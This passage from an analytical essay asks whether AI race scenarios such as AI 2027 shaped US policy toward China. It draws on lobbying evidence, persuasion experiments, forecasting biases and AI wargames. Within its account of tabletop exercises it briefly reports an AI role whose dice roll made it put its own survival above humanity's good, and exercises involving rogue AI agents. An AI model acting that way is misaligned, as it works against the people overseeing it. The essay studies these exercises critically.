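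Judged by the same three-part test, the lobbying explanation does well on exposure, since companies testified in person and officials asked for their advice. The timing also fits, because the companies were making these arguments years before the scenarios appeared. The evidence that they changed anyone's mind is weaker. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. If so, the companies may have chosen the argument because officials already believed it. Mark Esper, then defence secretary, asked technology companies for help against China in 2019, so some of the demand for military AI came from the government.

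The companies also disagreed about policy. Anthropic says the race requires tighter controls on chips. Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world, and trade groups representing Amazon and Microsoft have also opposed stricter controls. Because both sides appeal to the race, belief in it cannot explain which side wins.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded two research institutes that helped shape the Biden administration's view of AI, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. People who feared that AI could escape human control therefore had routes into government before Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote AI 2027. An official who talks about short timelines and decisive advantage may have learned the ideas from a colleague on the fellowship. The foundation, now called Coefficient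 Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, as the publication discloses.

Scenarios could still matter to officials who already agree with them. They might make these officials more willing to act, or give them a vivid example for persuading sceptical colleagues. These effects are hard to see from outside because the officials' public positions would stay the same.

### The Action Plan, chip sales and talks with Beijing

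The AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025, less than four months after AI 2027 and two months after Vance said he had read the scenario. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the plan had 103 recommendations, and most had made some progress a year later. The plan calls itself a "roadmap to win the race", so it accepted the race that AI 2027 describes and recommended moving faster, which AI 2027 treats as the dangerous choice.

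The plan has more in common with *Situational Awareness*, since Aschenbrenner also wanted the government to make it easier to build datacentres and power plants. But OpenAI had also asked for faster construction and more government use of AI, both of which are among the plan's main measures. AI 2027 cannot have caused the administration's choice of lighter regulation, because Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, ten weeks before the scenario appeared.

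Chip policy shows why a single decision is weak evidence of influence. In the spring of 2025, the administration stopped China from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues welcomed the decision as a sign that the White House could listen to smart people about AI. But the administration later let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Anyone who had credited the first decision to arguments like those in AI 2027 would have to explain why the same arguments didn't prevent the second. A simpler explanation is that officials disagreed among themselves and Nvidia lobbied hard. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

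Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in September 2026, less than three months after *AI 2040* recommended a deal between their countries, but again the idea was much older. According to Obsolete, Xi reportedly called for more dialogue and cooperation and described AI as a global challenge when he met Biden in Peru in November 2024. Beall had suggested limited talks with China at the June 2025 hearing. More powerful models had also given both governments new reasons to talk.

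Officials can also agree to talk without giving up the race. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead any discussions with China. According to Transformer, he wrote at about the same time that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. He could see the talks as part of the competition.

Timing is weak evidence of influence, partly because the scenarios appeared so often. Every American decision on AI and China from June 2024 to the end of 2026 came within 14 months of one of the four. The scenarios also recommend such different policies that almost any decision will match at least one recommendation. A new datacentre programme fits Aschenbrenner's advice, a tighter chip rule fits Anthropic's, and talks with Beijing fit the advice in *AI 2040*.

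A more unusual policy would be better evidence of a scenario's influence. Few people outside the AI Futures Project have proposed that the United States put its datacentres in Mongolia and China put its own in Canada. If American negotiators suggested that to Beijing, it would be reasonable to suspect that some of them had read *AI 2040*.

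## Experiments on legislators, forecasters and readers

The public record rarely shows what an official would have believed without reading a scenario. Researchers can estimate this for a group of people by running a randomised experiment. If they choose at random who reads a text, and the readers then answer questions differently from the rest, the text is probably the reason.

In the most relevant experiment, politicians received a story about competition with China, but in a short email rather than a scenario forecast. Other researchers have studied how detail affects forecasts and how fiction affects political opinions, mostly among professional forecasters or ordinary citizens.

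### Stories and fact sheets for state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories about AI attract politicians' attention as effectively as expert information does. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

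Each office received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only background about the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. A legislator might read about growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

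The Schiffs measured engagement by counting clicks on links, webinar registrations and attendance. Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent compared with the control emails, and stories increased it by 34 percent. The Schiffs treat the two as equally effective. Both increases are relative, so if a hypothetical 50 in every 1,000 offices responded to the control email, 64 would respond to expert information and 67 to a story.

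In a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) call the stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information. That goes further than their measurements. The experiment is very good evidence that a story can cause a politician to look at something, but it did not measure what anyone believed before or after looking. A legislator might click on a story about China because she agrees with it, doubts it, or has a bill on AI to prepare for. The emails went to offices, so an aide might have clicked instead.

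Legislators engaged as much with the ethical emails as with the competitive ones, regardless of party, although Samm Sacks's remark about the power of the word "China" in Washington would suggest much more engagement with the competitive emails. State legislators have little responsibility for foreign policy, and the Schiffs ran their experiment a year before ChatGPT appeared, so members of a congressional committee on China in 2025 might well have responded differently.

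Offices in better-staffed legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI legislation. The second result suggests that outside messages have more effect while a subject is still new to politicians. If that also holds in Washington, a scenario published in 2025 could have changed officials' views on superintelligence, which many had hardly considered, more than their views on China, which they had been discussing for years.

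In *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To*, researchers emailed political candidates an unsolicited offer of a report in the busy weeks before an election, and about 25 percent accessed it within 14 days. The researchers take this as a sign that politicians are eager for information about social problems. The result makes it more plausible that a well-publicised scenario would reach officials, though opening a report takes a few seconds and reading AI 2027 takes much longer.

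### From attention to support

*When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages, which campaigners routinely recommend, can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Childcare is very different from AI, and legislators have firm views about it and personal experience of it. But the result shows that clicks, the Schiffs' measure of success, could rise while support fell. Some critics of AI 2027 suspect that it similarly held officials' attention but left them keener to race.

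Direct lobbying does not reliably change politicians' minds either. Interest groups spend more than $3 billion a year on professional lobbyists in Congress, but according to *Limits of Lobbying*, credible estimates of lobbying's effect are hard to find and the few experiments have mixed results. In one experiment, a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to give their support. This should lower confidence in both main explanations for Washington's belief in an AI race. If a personal call from a professional often fails, an online story or AI companies' repeated warnings about China may fail too.

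Surveys could at least show what officials think, and repeated surveys could show when they changed their minds. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states to study how AI policy, which at first appeared bipartisan, became partisan. The survey questions were about AI policy rather than AGI. To assess AI 2027's effect, a researcher would want officials' answers, from before and after April 2025, to more specific questions, such as how likely they think it is that China has a state programme to build superintelligence. Even then, DeepSeek or a new American model could have caused a change, so a survey would narrow the possible causes without identifying one.

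### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

A scenario may change how likely an official thinks a particular future is, whether or not it changes his policy. Psychologists have studied this effect for more than 40 years. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) states the basic rule: the probability of two things both happening cannot exceed the probability of either one (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)), because every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens.

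People break this rule because they often judge a description's probability by how well it fits their idea of how the world works. Tversky and Kahneman call this representativeness. Adding a detail can improve the fit while making the description less probable.

In their best-known political example, from the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, while another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although their scenario was only one way relations could have broken down. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

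Separate groups judged the two versions, so none of the forecasters contradicted himself. Readers of a scenario also see only one version. Someone who finishes AI 2027 has not also read a version without the theft of Agent-2. "The American government refuses to pause AI development" seems a bare assertion. "China steals the best American model, closes the gap to two months, and the American government refuses to pause" seems more likely because it gives a reason for the refusal. But it is less likely, since the government could refuse for many other reasons, including competition between American companies.

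Some of the forecasters' mistake may have been in their estimates for the shorter version. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland might have set the probability of a diplomatic break too low, and reading about the invasion could have given him good reason to raise it. Scenarios can help in the same way by reminding an official of a cause he had overlooked. If AI 2027 convinces him that model weights are easy to steal, he should raise his estimate of the chance that China will have a near-frontier model in 2027. He should still think it more likely that China will have such a model than that China will steal the weights and have one.

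According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, Philip Tetlock asked experts to rate how likely three possible outcomes of a political or economic event were, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. They rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could compare the answers with what happened.

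Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is also known for finding that scenario exercises inflated experts' probabilities. An expert who imagines in detail how a government could fall finds that outcome more believable. If she then imagines how it could survive, she finds that more believable too, and her probabilities can add up to more than 100 percent. Someone who reads *AI 2027*, Anthropic's 2028 paper and *AI 2040* in one week could give a 50 percent chance to China catching up through theft, 40 percent to America pulling far ahead, and 30 percent to the two countries making a deal first. She could spot the mistake by adding up the figures, provided that she had defined the three futures so that only one could happen, but most readers never write down any figures.

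AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how a question is framed. Sarma and colleagues report that, even with a single definition of advanced AI, different framings can shift survey estimates of its arrival by ten to 15 years. That is several times the length of AI 2027's timetable, which takes less than three years to reach the decisive vote. If framing affects specialists this much, a vivid scenario would probably also change the estimates of officials with less technical knowledge.

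### When the steps depend on one another

If a scenario has ten independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance. For an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93 percent, and few people would claim that much confidence about a single decision by the Chinese leadership.

The steps in a real scenario are seldom independent, however, and this can greatly change the probability of the whole story. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of the ten steps has a 95 percent chance if it is fast and a 65 percent chance if it is slow. Each step's chance still averages 80 percent. But the complete story has about a 60 percent chance if progress is fast and about a 1 percent chance if it is slow, which gives an overall probability of about 31 percent, nearly three times as high as before.

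Critics who multiply ten moderate probabilities together can underestimate how likely a scenario is, because one development can make several of its events more likely. In AI 2027, fast AI progress would alarm both governments, make OpenBrain's weights more valuable to steal and make each month of delay a bigger setback. But it would do little to persuade Chinese companies to share their secrets, and it would not help an insider copy the weights without being caught. A fair estimate has to treat those last two steps separately.

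An outcome can also be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If five independent ten-step routes led to the same outcome, and each had about an 11 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 43 percent. China might nearly match American AI by stealing weights, but also by distillation, by inventing better algorithms or by renting chips abroad. Critics therefore can't show that Chinese parity is unlikely just by showing that the theft is unlikely. By the same reasoning, defenders can't justify the details of AI 2027's plot by pointing out that its ending could come about in some other way.

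### One path among many

Defenders of scenarios can also say that any detailed story about the future is improbable, including a dull one. A month-by-month forecast of 2025 to 2027 in which nothing surprising happened would almost certainly have been wrong too. A scenario is one sample from the many courses that events could take, and people can learn from it without expecting the future to match it. An engineer might similarly test a bridge design against one simulated storm, although no real storm will be exactly like it.

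This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it makes the choice of path more important. The engineer learns little from one storm if she picked it because it was the most dramatic. A reader would learn more from several paths that differ on the points in dispute. AI 2027 has two endings, but they share everything up to October 2027, including the Chinese awakening, the pooling of companies and the theft. The endings therefore illustrate what might follow from different American decisions but show only one version of China.

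Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can use such stories without believing them if planners agree in advance which observable events would make them reconsider their assumptions. Their examples include AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI taking over more than half of AI research. They also note that plans for a difficult future are often useful in easier ones. Better protection for model weights, for instance, would be worth having to stop criminals even if Beijing never tried to steal them.

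The same method would work for assumptions about China. After reading AI 2027, an official could watch for a forced pooling of chips and judge from real events whether it had happened.

### When possibility replaces probability

Officials sometimes stop asking how likely a scenario is. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, describes how security planners use fictional scenarios to think about AI. It contrasts probabilistic thinking, which weighs outcomes by their likelihood, with what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, which focuses on how bad an outcome would be. Montgomery and Nelson base their argument on a review of earlier psychological and historical research and did not test officials themselves.

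One reason they see for the switch is that planners who work with probabilities tend to round very small ones down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration had warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons, but did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely. Another reason is that nobody may be able to estimate the probabilities for a new technology. Asking what would happen if an event did occur can still expose weaknesses that a government can fix, such as too few hospital beds for an epidemic.

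But ignoring probability can do as much harm as underestimating it. Montgomery and Nelson's worst example is the "one percent doctrine", which told American officials to treat a threat with a 1 percent chance of being real as a certainty. They blame this thinking for the excessive vigilance about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. If officials applied the doctrine to AI, a single scenario could justify almost anything. Nobody can show that the chance of a secret Chinese superintelligence programme is below 1 percent, so an official who followed the rule would have to act as if one existed.

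Fear makes this mistake easier to make. People who feel threatened tend to treat something that could happen as something that probably will. They also give more weight to possible losses than to equal gains. A scenario in which the second country to reach superintelligence loses everything is therefore more persuasive than one in which both countries grow moderately richer, however likely each is.

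The conjunction effect and the neglect of probability call for different remedies. Writing down a probability for each step and multiplying can help an official who overestimates how likely a vivid scenario is. It will not change the mind of an official who already accepts that the scenario is improbable but thinks the stakes are too high to take the chance. He needs to compare it with other improbable disasters, including those his own precautions could cause, such as a Chinese crash programme set off by an American one.

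Montgomery and Nelson cite a historical case in which planning for one danger may have increased another. In 1960, according to research by Nancy Kanwisher, 90 percent of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the government to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert and to design its command system for speed, both of which made an accidental war more likely. The scenarios were probably not the only cause, since Soviet missiles could arrive within half an hour. The AI race poses a similar risk, because a story about having no time to pause could lead a government to remove opportunities to pause.

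Montgomery and Nelson support the usual advice to give planners several scenarios instead of one, and want these to include ordinary futures as well as exotic ones, but they warn that this may not be enough. Decision-makers often fix on one scenario anyway, usually the one that best fits what they already believe. When an agency commissions scenarios about a threat, its officials may also come to see that threat as more likely simply because they have spent time thinking about it.

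They also recommend rewriting the future as little as possible. A useful scenario should not depend on sudden technical breakthroughs, or on an adversary who adopts AI perfectly and completely. The advice about adversaries is a fair criticism of AI 2027, in which rival Chinese companies pool their models and datacentres within about a year. The advice about technology now looks weaker. In 2020 Montgomery and Nelson warned against assuming an imminent "singularity", a point at which AI progress runs out of human control, but forecasters on Metaculus have since brought their median date for human-level AI forward by almost four decades. A planner who had kept strictly to the capabilities of 2020 would have been poorly prepared for that change, but would have been right to expect ministries and armies to keep testing and buying equipment slowly.

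### Science fiction and killer robots

Research on ordinary readers and viewers offers some evidence about whether fiction changes political opinions. Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without human control. People who favour them often say that the public opposes them because of films such as *The Terminator*, and Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots" in the hope of winning the public over.

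Young and Carpenter describe their experiment in an article on Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about the science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the science fiction questions first, and the other half answered them last. The experiment also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference. Neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

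In Young and Carpenter's study, people who had watched a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if they had answered the questions about films first. The films may not have caused the opposition, because people who worry about machines may choose to watch more stories about them. The effect of answering the film questions first is better evidence, because the researchers set the order of the questions. It suggests that a reference to fiction can activate ideas a person already has, but has little effect on everyone else.

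Montgomery and Nelson mention the link between watching films about armed AI and opposing the weapons, but not the lack of any effect on the wider public. This omission makes fiction seem more influential than Young and Carpenter found it to be. Young and Carpenter's results suggest that a passing mention of AI 2027 in a speech would change few minds. People who had already read widely about superintelligence might react more strongly, but they need the least persuading.

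Claims of necessity may have more effect on opinion than frightening labels. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that the American public becomes more supportive of autonomous weapons when researchers present them as more necessary, which he defined in several ways. The race narrative is mainly a claim that even people who dislike rapid AI development have no choice because of China. On this evidence, the two-month gap in AI 2027 is more likely to affect readers' views on policy than the robots and bioweapons in its race ending.

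### Dystopias, news and a film about climate policy

Some experiments have found larger effects from fiction. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three of them, with 272 adults recruited online and about 700 college students. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel government, and watched clips from the film. Others did the same with *Divergent*, watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, followed news reports about protests in Thailand, or saw nothing.

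Jones and Paris then asked participants to rate how far various actions would be justified if a government seemed unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The table shows the results for *The Hunger Games*. Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Some differences do not match the averages exactly because of rounding.

| Action | Average, *Hunger Games* group | Average, no-media group | Difference, all three studies | Third study, compared with no media | Third study, compared with news |
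|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 | +6* | +7 | +4 |
| Cyberattacks | 34 | 30 | +5* | 0 | 0 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 | +6* | +5 | +7* |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 | +7* | +5 | +6 |

A short extract and a few clips made people somewhat more accepting of political violence, though the average participant still considered it mostly unjustified. The *Fast and Furious* scenes had no significant effect, so violent images alone do not explain the change. The story probably mattered because it portrayed rebellion as a just response to oppression. Participants' trust in politicians did not fall, so the results did not support fears that dark fiction makes people more cynical.

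On the website Good Authority, Jones and Paris also say that fictional narratives are sometimes more powerful than real news. The evidence for this is weaker and comes from the third study. The *Hunger Games* group scored about 5 points higher on violence than the no-media group, a difference that was not statistically significant given the sample size. The gap between the fiction and news groups was slightly larger, partly because the news group scored a little below the no-media group. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and make it easier to reach significance. Together, the three studies are good evidence that dystopian fiction has some effect, but not that it has more effect than journalism.

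Their participants also judged a moral principle in the abstract. A reader of AI 2027 who becomes more worried about China has changed an opinion about a real government, and can compare the story with other information about it. Officials have much more of that information than students do. But *The Hunger Games* is set in an invented country, whereas AI 2027 includes footnotes and estimates of chip production, so its readers have more reason to treat its events as evidence.

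A larger experiment came closer to measuring this sort of belief. In *The narrative of policy change* (2023), Page, Ruebeck and Walsh tested about 6,000 people online. Some learned facts about the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law that funds clean energy. Others watched a short fictional story, loosely based on the law's background, about people campaigning for climate policy. The researchers then asked participants whether they thought the government responded to what citizens do.

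The facts strengthened that belief by 0.07 standard deviations and the story by 0.5. If opinions follow a bell curve, the facts would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile, and the story would move the same person to about the 69th. The story also led people to look for 54 percent more information about climate marches and give 19 percent more to lobbying organisations, while the facts alone had no effect on such activity.

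This film provides the strongest evidence that a short piece of fiction could change how people see politics and lead them to act. But it showed campaigners succeeding, which gave viewers an encouraging example to follow, while most AI scenarios give readers very little to do. The film's message was also about the viewers' own government, so they could compare it with their experience. Few American readers have any experience of the Chinese Politburo, so they would have less prior knowledge that might make them doubt a story about it. The effect of AI 2027 on beliefs about China could therefore be larger or smaller than the film's effect.

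### Testing AI 2027 on the people it might influence

None of these researchers gave policymakers *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's 2028 paper or *AI 2040* and measured what they believed afterwards. The Schiffs came closest, by sending an email about competition with China and counting clicks. The other studies measured how other people responded to Poland, killer robots, *The Hunger Games* or climate campaigners. Applying those results to officials means assuming that officials would respond to a scenario about China in the same way.

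Researchers could test the effect of scenario forecasts directly by randomly assigning congressional staff to four groups. One group would read AI 2027, another would read the same story with DeepCent replaced by an American company, a third would read a policy paper with the same argument, and the fourth would read nothing. All of them would then estimate the chance that China has a state programme to build superintelligence, and say whether they would support a three-month pause. The researchers would repeat the questions some months later, because an effect that disappears within a week is unlikely to influence a law.

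Comparing the two versions of the story would show how much difference China makes, and comparing the story with the policy paper would show the effect of the narrative form. Readers' answers to the question about the Chinese programme would also show whether they had mistaken the plot for evidence.

Finding enough participants would be harder. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 63 people per group to detect an effect as large as the climate film's, but about 3,200 per group to detect one as small as that of the facts about the law. The Schiffs chose state legislators partly because there are so many of them. Congress has only 535 voting members, so researchers studying it would have to rely on staff, who are more numerous but do not vote. Many staff will have heard of AI 2027 by now, so a new, unpublished scenario would give a cleaner result.

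## Tabletop exercises on an AI race

Participants in a tabletop exercise make the decisions that a scenario's author would otherwise make. Congressional staff have played one based on AI 2027, and members of Congress have played another about Chinese cyberattacks that use AI. Such exercises are weak evidence of how China would behave in a race. They might change what the players believe about China, but the published evidence for that is almost entirely impressions and testimonials.

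### A game of Intelligence Rising

The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising, which began as a loose role-play in 2017 and gained formal rules in 2019. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget, scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and a research capacity that represents its scientists, data and chips. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and each turn covers about two years.

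During a turn, the teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team picks up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and assigns its researchers to projects on a chart where basic advances unlock more powerful systems. Teams can keep some of these choices secret. For example, Alphabet might openly set up research centres in Africa while the Chinese government secretly hacks Alphabet to copy its work.

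The facilitator then decides what the moves achieve, often by rolling dice, and describes the new state of the world. The facilitator responds to secret moves privately. No rulebook could cover every policy a player might invent, so the facilitator has a lot of discretion. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may require the team to overcome opposition in Congress or a legal challenge first. New AI products also cause problems such as unemployment and disinformation, which reduce a score for global stability if nobody deals with them.

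The most advanced systems on the chart include AGI. When a team is ready to deploy one, the facilitator almost always asks whether the team would rather wait for safety reasons. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. Afterwards the facilitators talk to the players and are supposed to write up what happened.

### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players acting for Beijing tended to prioritize aligned AI, and took safety at least as seriously as those acting for Washington. Players acting for companies were the least careful. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners as they got close to building the most powerful systems. No team delayed deployment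 because of imminent safety concerns.

In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. The facilitators call these teams, which could be American or Chinese, "bad losers". With no treaty to protect their country's independence, the players saw the rival's AI as a threat to the country's survival and felt justified in attacking. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to take over TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan. The Chinese leaders in AI 2027 have the same motive but never invade.

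Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, and at least one team usually cheated on those agreements. The games that went well generally involved early cooperation and often a pause before AGI, though the facilitators admit that a pause may be less realistic.

Running the game also made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. These views are almost the opposite of the race narrative, in which a Chinese victory is the main thing to prevent.

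### The players and the rules

The Chinese teams' caution is not evidence of how Beijing would act, because the players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent Europeans and North Americans. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and one in Singapore, with most of the rest online or elsewhere in Europe. Many players found Western roles more comfortable than Chinese ones, and the facilitators doubt that playing a role confidently means playing it accurately. They noticed that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

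The participants were also unusually interested in the subject. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Existing groups, such as university courses, think tanks and AI companies, arranged the others, often after hearing about the game by word of mouth. When one of these players has China fund safety research, we learn what someone who worries about AI thinks a sensible government would do. A decision by the same team to invade Taiwan is no better evidence of what China would do.

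Some of the other findings owe a lot to the rules:

| What the facilitators saw | What the rules contribute |
|---|---|
| Companies moved faster than governments could regulate them | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
| China nationalised its companies more easily | American nationalisation has to pass extra checks |
| China was steadier than the United States | The American team faces an election every two turns |
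| Games often ended badly when several teams deployed advanced AI | Each system has its own safety roll, and one failure is enough |

The last rule has a large effect. If each system had a 70 percent chance of being safe, two independent systems would have only a 49 percent chance of both being safe. The rule is a reasonable guess about the real world, but the designers made that guess before anyone played, so another 43 games with the same rules would not test it.

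Time limits may also make players more reckless. A team that waits on the last turn may never deploy its AI, and a team that breaks a treaty on that turn doesn't have to face its rivals again. Real governments usually expect to keep dealing with each other. Superintelligence might really be a last turn if the first country to build it gained a decisive strategic advantage, because the loser would have no chance to retaliate, but whether it would gain that advantage is disputed.

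A single ruling by a moderator can teach players something that nobody has shown to be true. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris played by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players had to take the moderator's word for this, as readers of a scenario have to take the author's, though the claim may well be true.

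Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. Their findings come from three facilitators who also designed the game, wrote the paper and regularly compared notes, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation. The facilitators filled in the written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so a good deal of the evidence depends on memory.

### From AI 2027 to a game and back

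The AI Futures Project has developed and run more than 30 versions of a shorter exercise for eight to 14 people. It opens in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights. The project chose this moment because it considers this the last part of the scenario that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

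The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a public session by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, starts its scenario later, in January 2028. Participants play the American government, the leading company's managers and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each half-hour turn covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else, rules on disputed actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

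Dice can also determine the AI's goals. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing an AI that had to put its own survival ahead of humanity's good after an unlucky roll. The group's choices could lead to endings other than the two in AI 2027, but the AI improved at the speed forecast in that scenario, and the facilitator came from the AI 2027 team.

Most runs end with superintelligence. All of them include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. Using these results as support for AI 2027 would be circular. About 25 earlier exercises helped the team write the scenario, and the exercise now takes its opening and pace of progress from it. In Montreal, the scenario was also the recommended reading. If players then produce a close race between America and China, that result partly reflects the material they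 were given.

At best, the games show what might follow from their starting point. If the world had a 10 percent chance of reaching that point and China invaded Taiwan in 30 percent of games, the chance of an invasion by that route would be only 3 percent, even if the players behaved exactly like real leaders. The games can't be used to check the 10 percent figure, because they all begin after the theft has succeeded.

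Players can still bring new information into the loop. A researcher from an AI company might point out that its managers would never act as the story describes, and the authors could change the next draft. The project mentions past participants who were researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. They are much more likely to spot a mistake about OpenAI than one about the Politburo.

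*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* sought a developer for a version in which language models would play the other characters. The aim was "eventually getting millions of people to play" and helping them understand the dynamics and risks of rapid AI progress. The exercise would then be a way to spread AI 2027's ideas, even if it also taught the authors something. Having a language model play China would be convenient, but its portrayal of the country would come from its training data and the designers' instructions.

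### Officials and legislators as players

Some exercises have involved people closer to power. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten RAND exercises about an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. The 119 participants included senior government officials. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of another RAND exercise, in which players acted as a committee of the president's top security advisers and responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a one-day workshop in Canada in March 2025, attended by security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives.

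These exercises show that officials will spend several hours on an imagined AI crisis. They are less relevant to the race narrative, since a pandemic or a rogue AI can threaten a country whether or not China is racing. The mock committee has one advantage over a game with a Chinese team, because its players had to advise an American president, a role that Washington insiders understand.

The clearest case involving elected politicians took place on 21 July 2026, when the think tank CSIS ran an exercise for members and staff of two House committees. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names five members who took part, including the Republicans Michael McCaul and Eli Crane and the Democrat Shri Thanedar. The scenario was about a war over Taiwan rather than a race to AGI, and it opened in summer 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise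 around the island and signs of cyberattacks on American ports, railways and airports.

According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the legislators and an AI agent playing Beijing divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets, and a side won a target by placing three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports. When the Americans protected the main transport sites but left commercial services exposed, it began attacking the software that military suppliers use to schedule and route cargo.

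Before play began, McCaul told the room that China was "three to five months behind us" in AI. He attributed his committee's knowledge of the latest AI to extensive briefings, in particular on Anthropic's Mythos model. A player might have learned the same thing from a race scenario, so anyone who interviewed him only afterwards could easily have concluded that he got the belief from the game.

### Do players change their minds?

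Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who facilitate Intelligence Rising, think the game can change players' beliefs a great deal. They say it made transformative AI easier to discuss, taught players to expect their plans to fail, and helped them see the motives of other countries and companies. If playing China does help people see its motives, the game might make some of them less hostile to Beijing. But the facilitators describe these effects as their own impressions from talking to players during and just after games, and say a separate study will use surveys and interviews to assess the game's influence more rigorously.

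They also noticed that players worried about privacy and disinformation in early turns and about catastrophe in later ones. The AI in the game becomes far more powerful as the turns pass, so players' concerns would change even if their opinions did not.

The AI Futures Project reports that many participants found its exercise helpful and that reviews were positive. Adler's account is more specific, and in its title he claims a real change in his thinking. But he was a researcher who already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, and the role he describes is a misaligned AI. We also can't tell from one enthusiastic player's account whether others were bored or unconvinced.

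Organisers could learn much more with little extra effort by asking players before and after the game how likely a Chinese superintelligence programme is, and by starting half the games with a China interested mainly in factories and exports. If the estimates moved in line with the version played, players would be picking up the exercise's own assumptions.

### The designers' defence

Designers usually reply that an exercise does not have to predict anything. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) presents the method as a way to explore possible futures and train people to avoid strategic mistakes. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped to develop the game *Intelligence Rising*, says the game lets decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions". In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project gives much the same reason for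 presenting its policy advice as a story.

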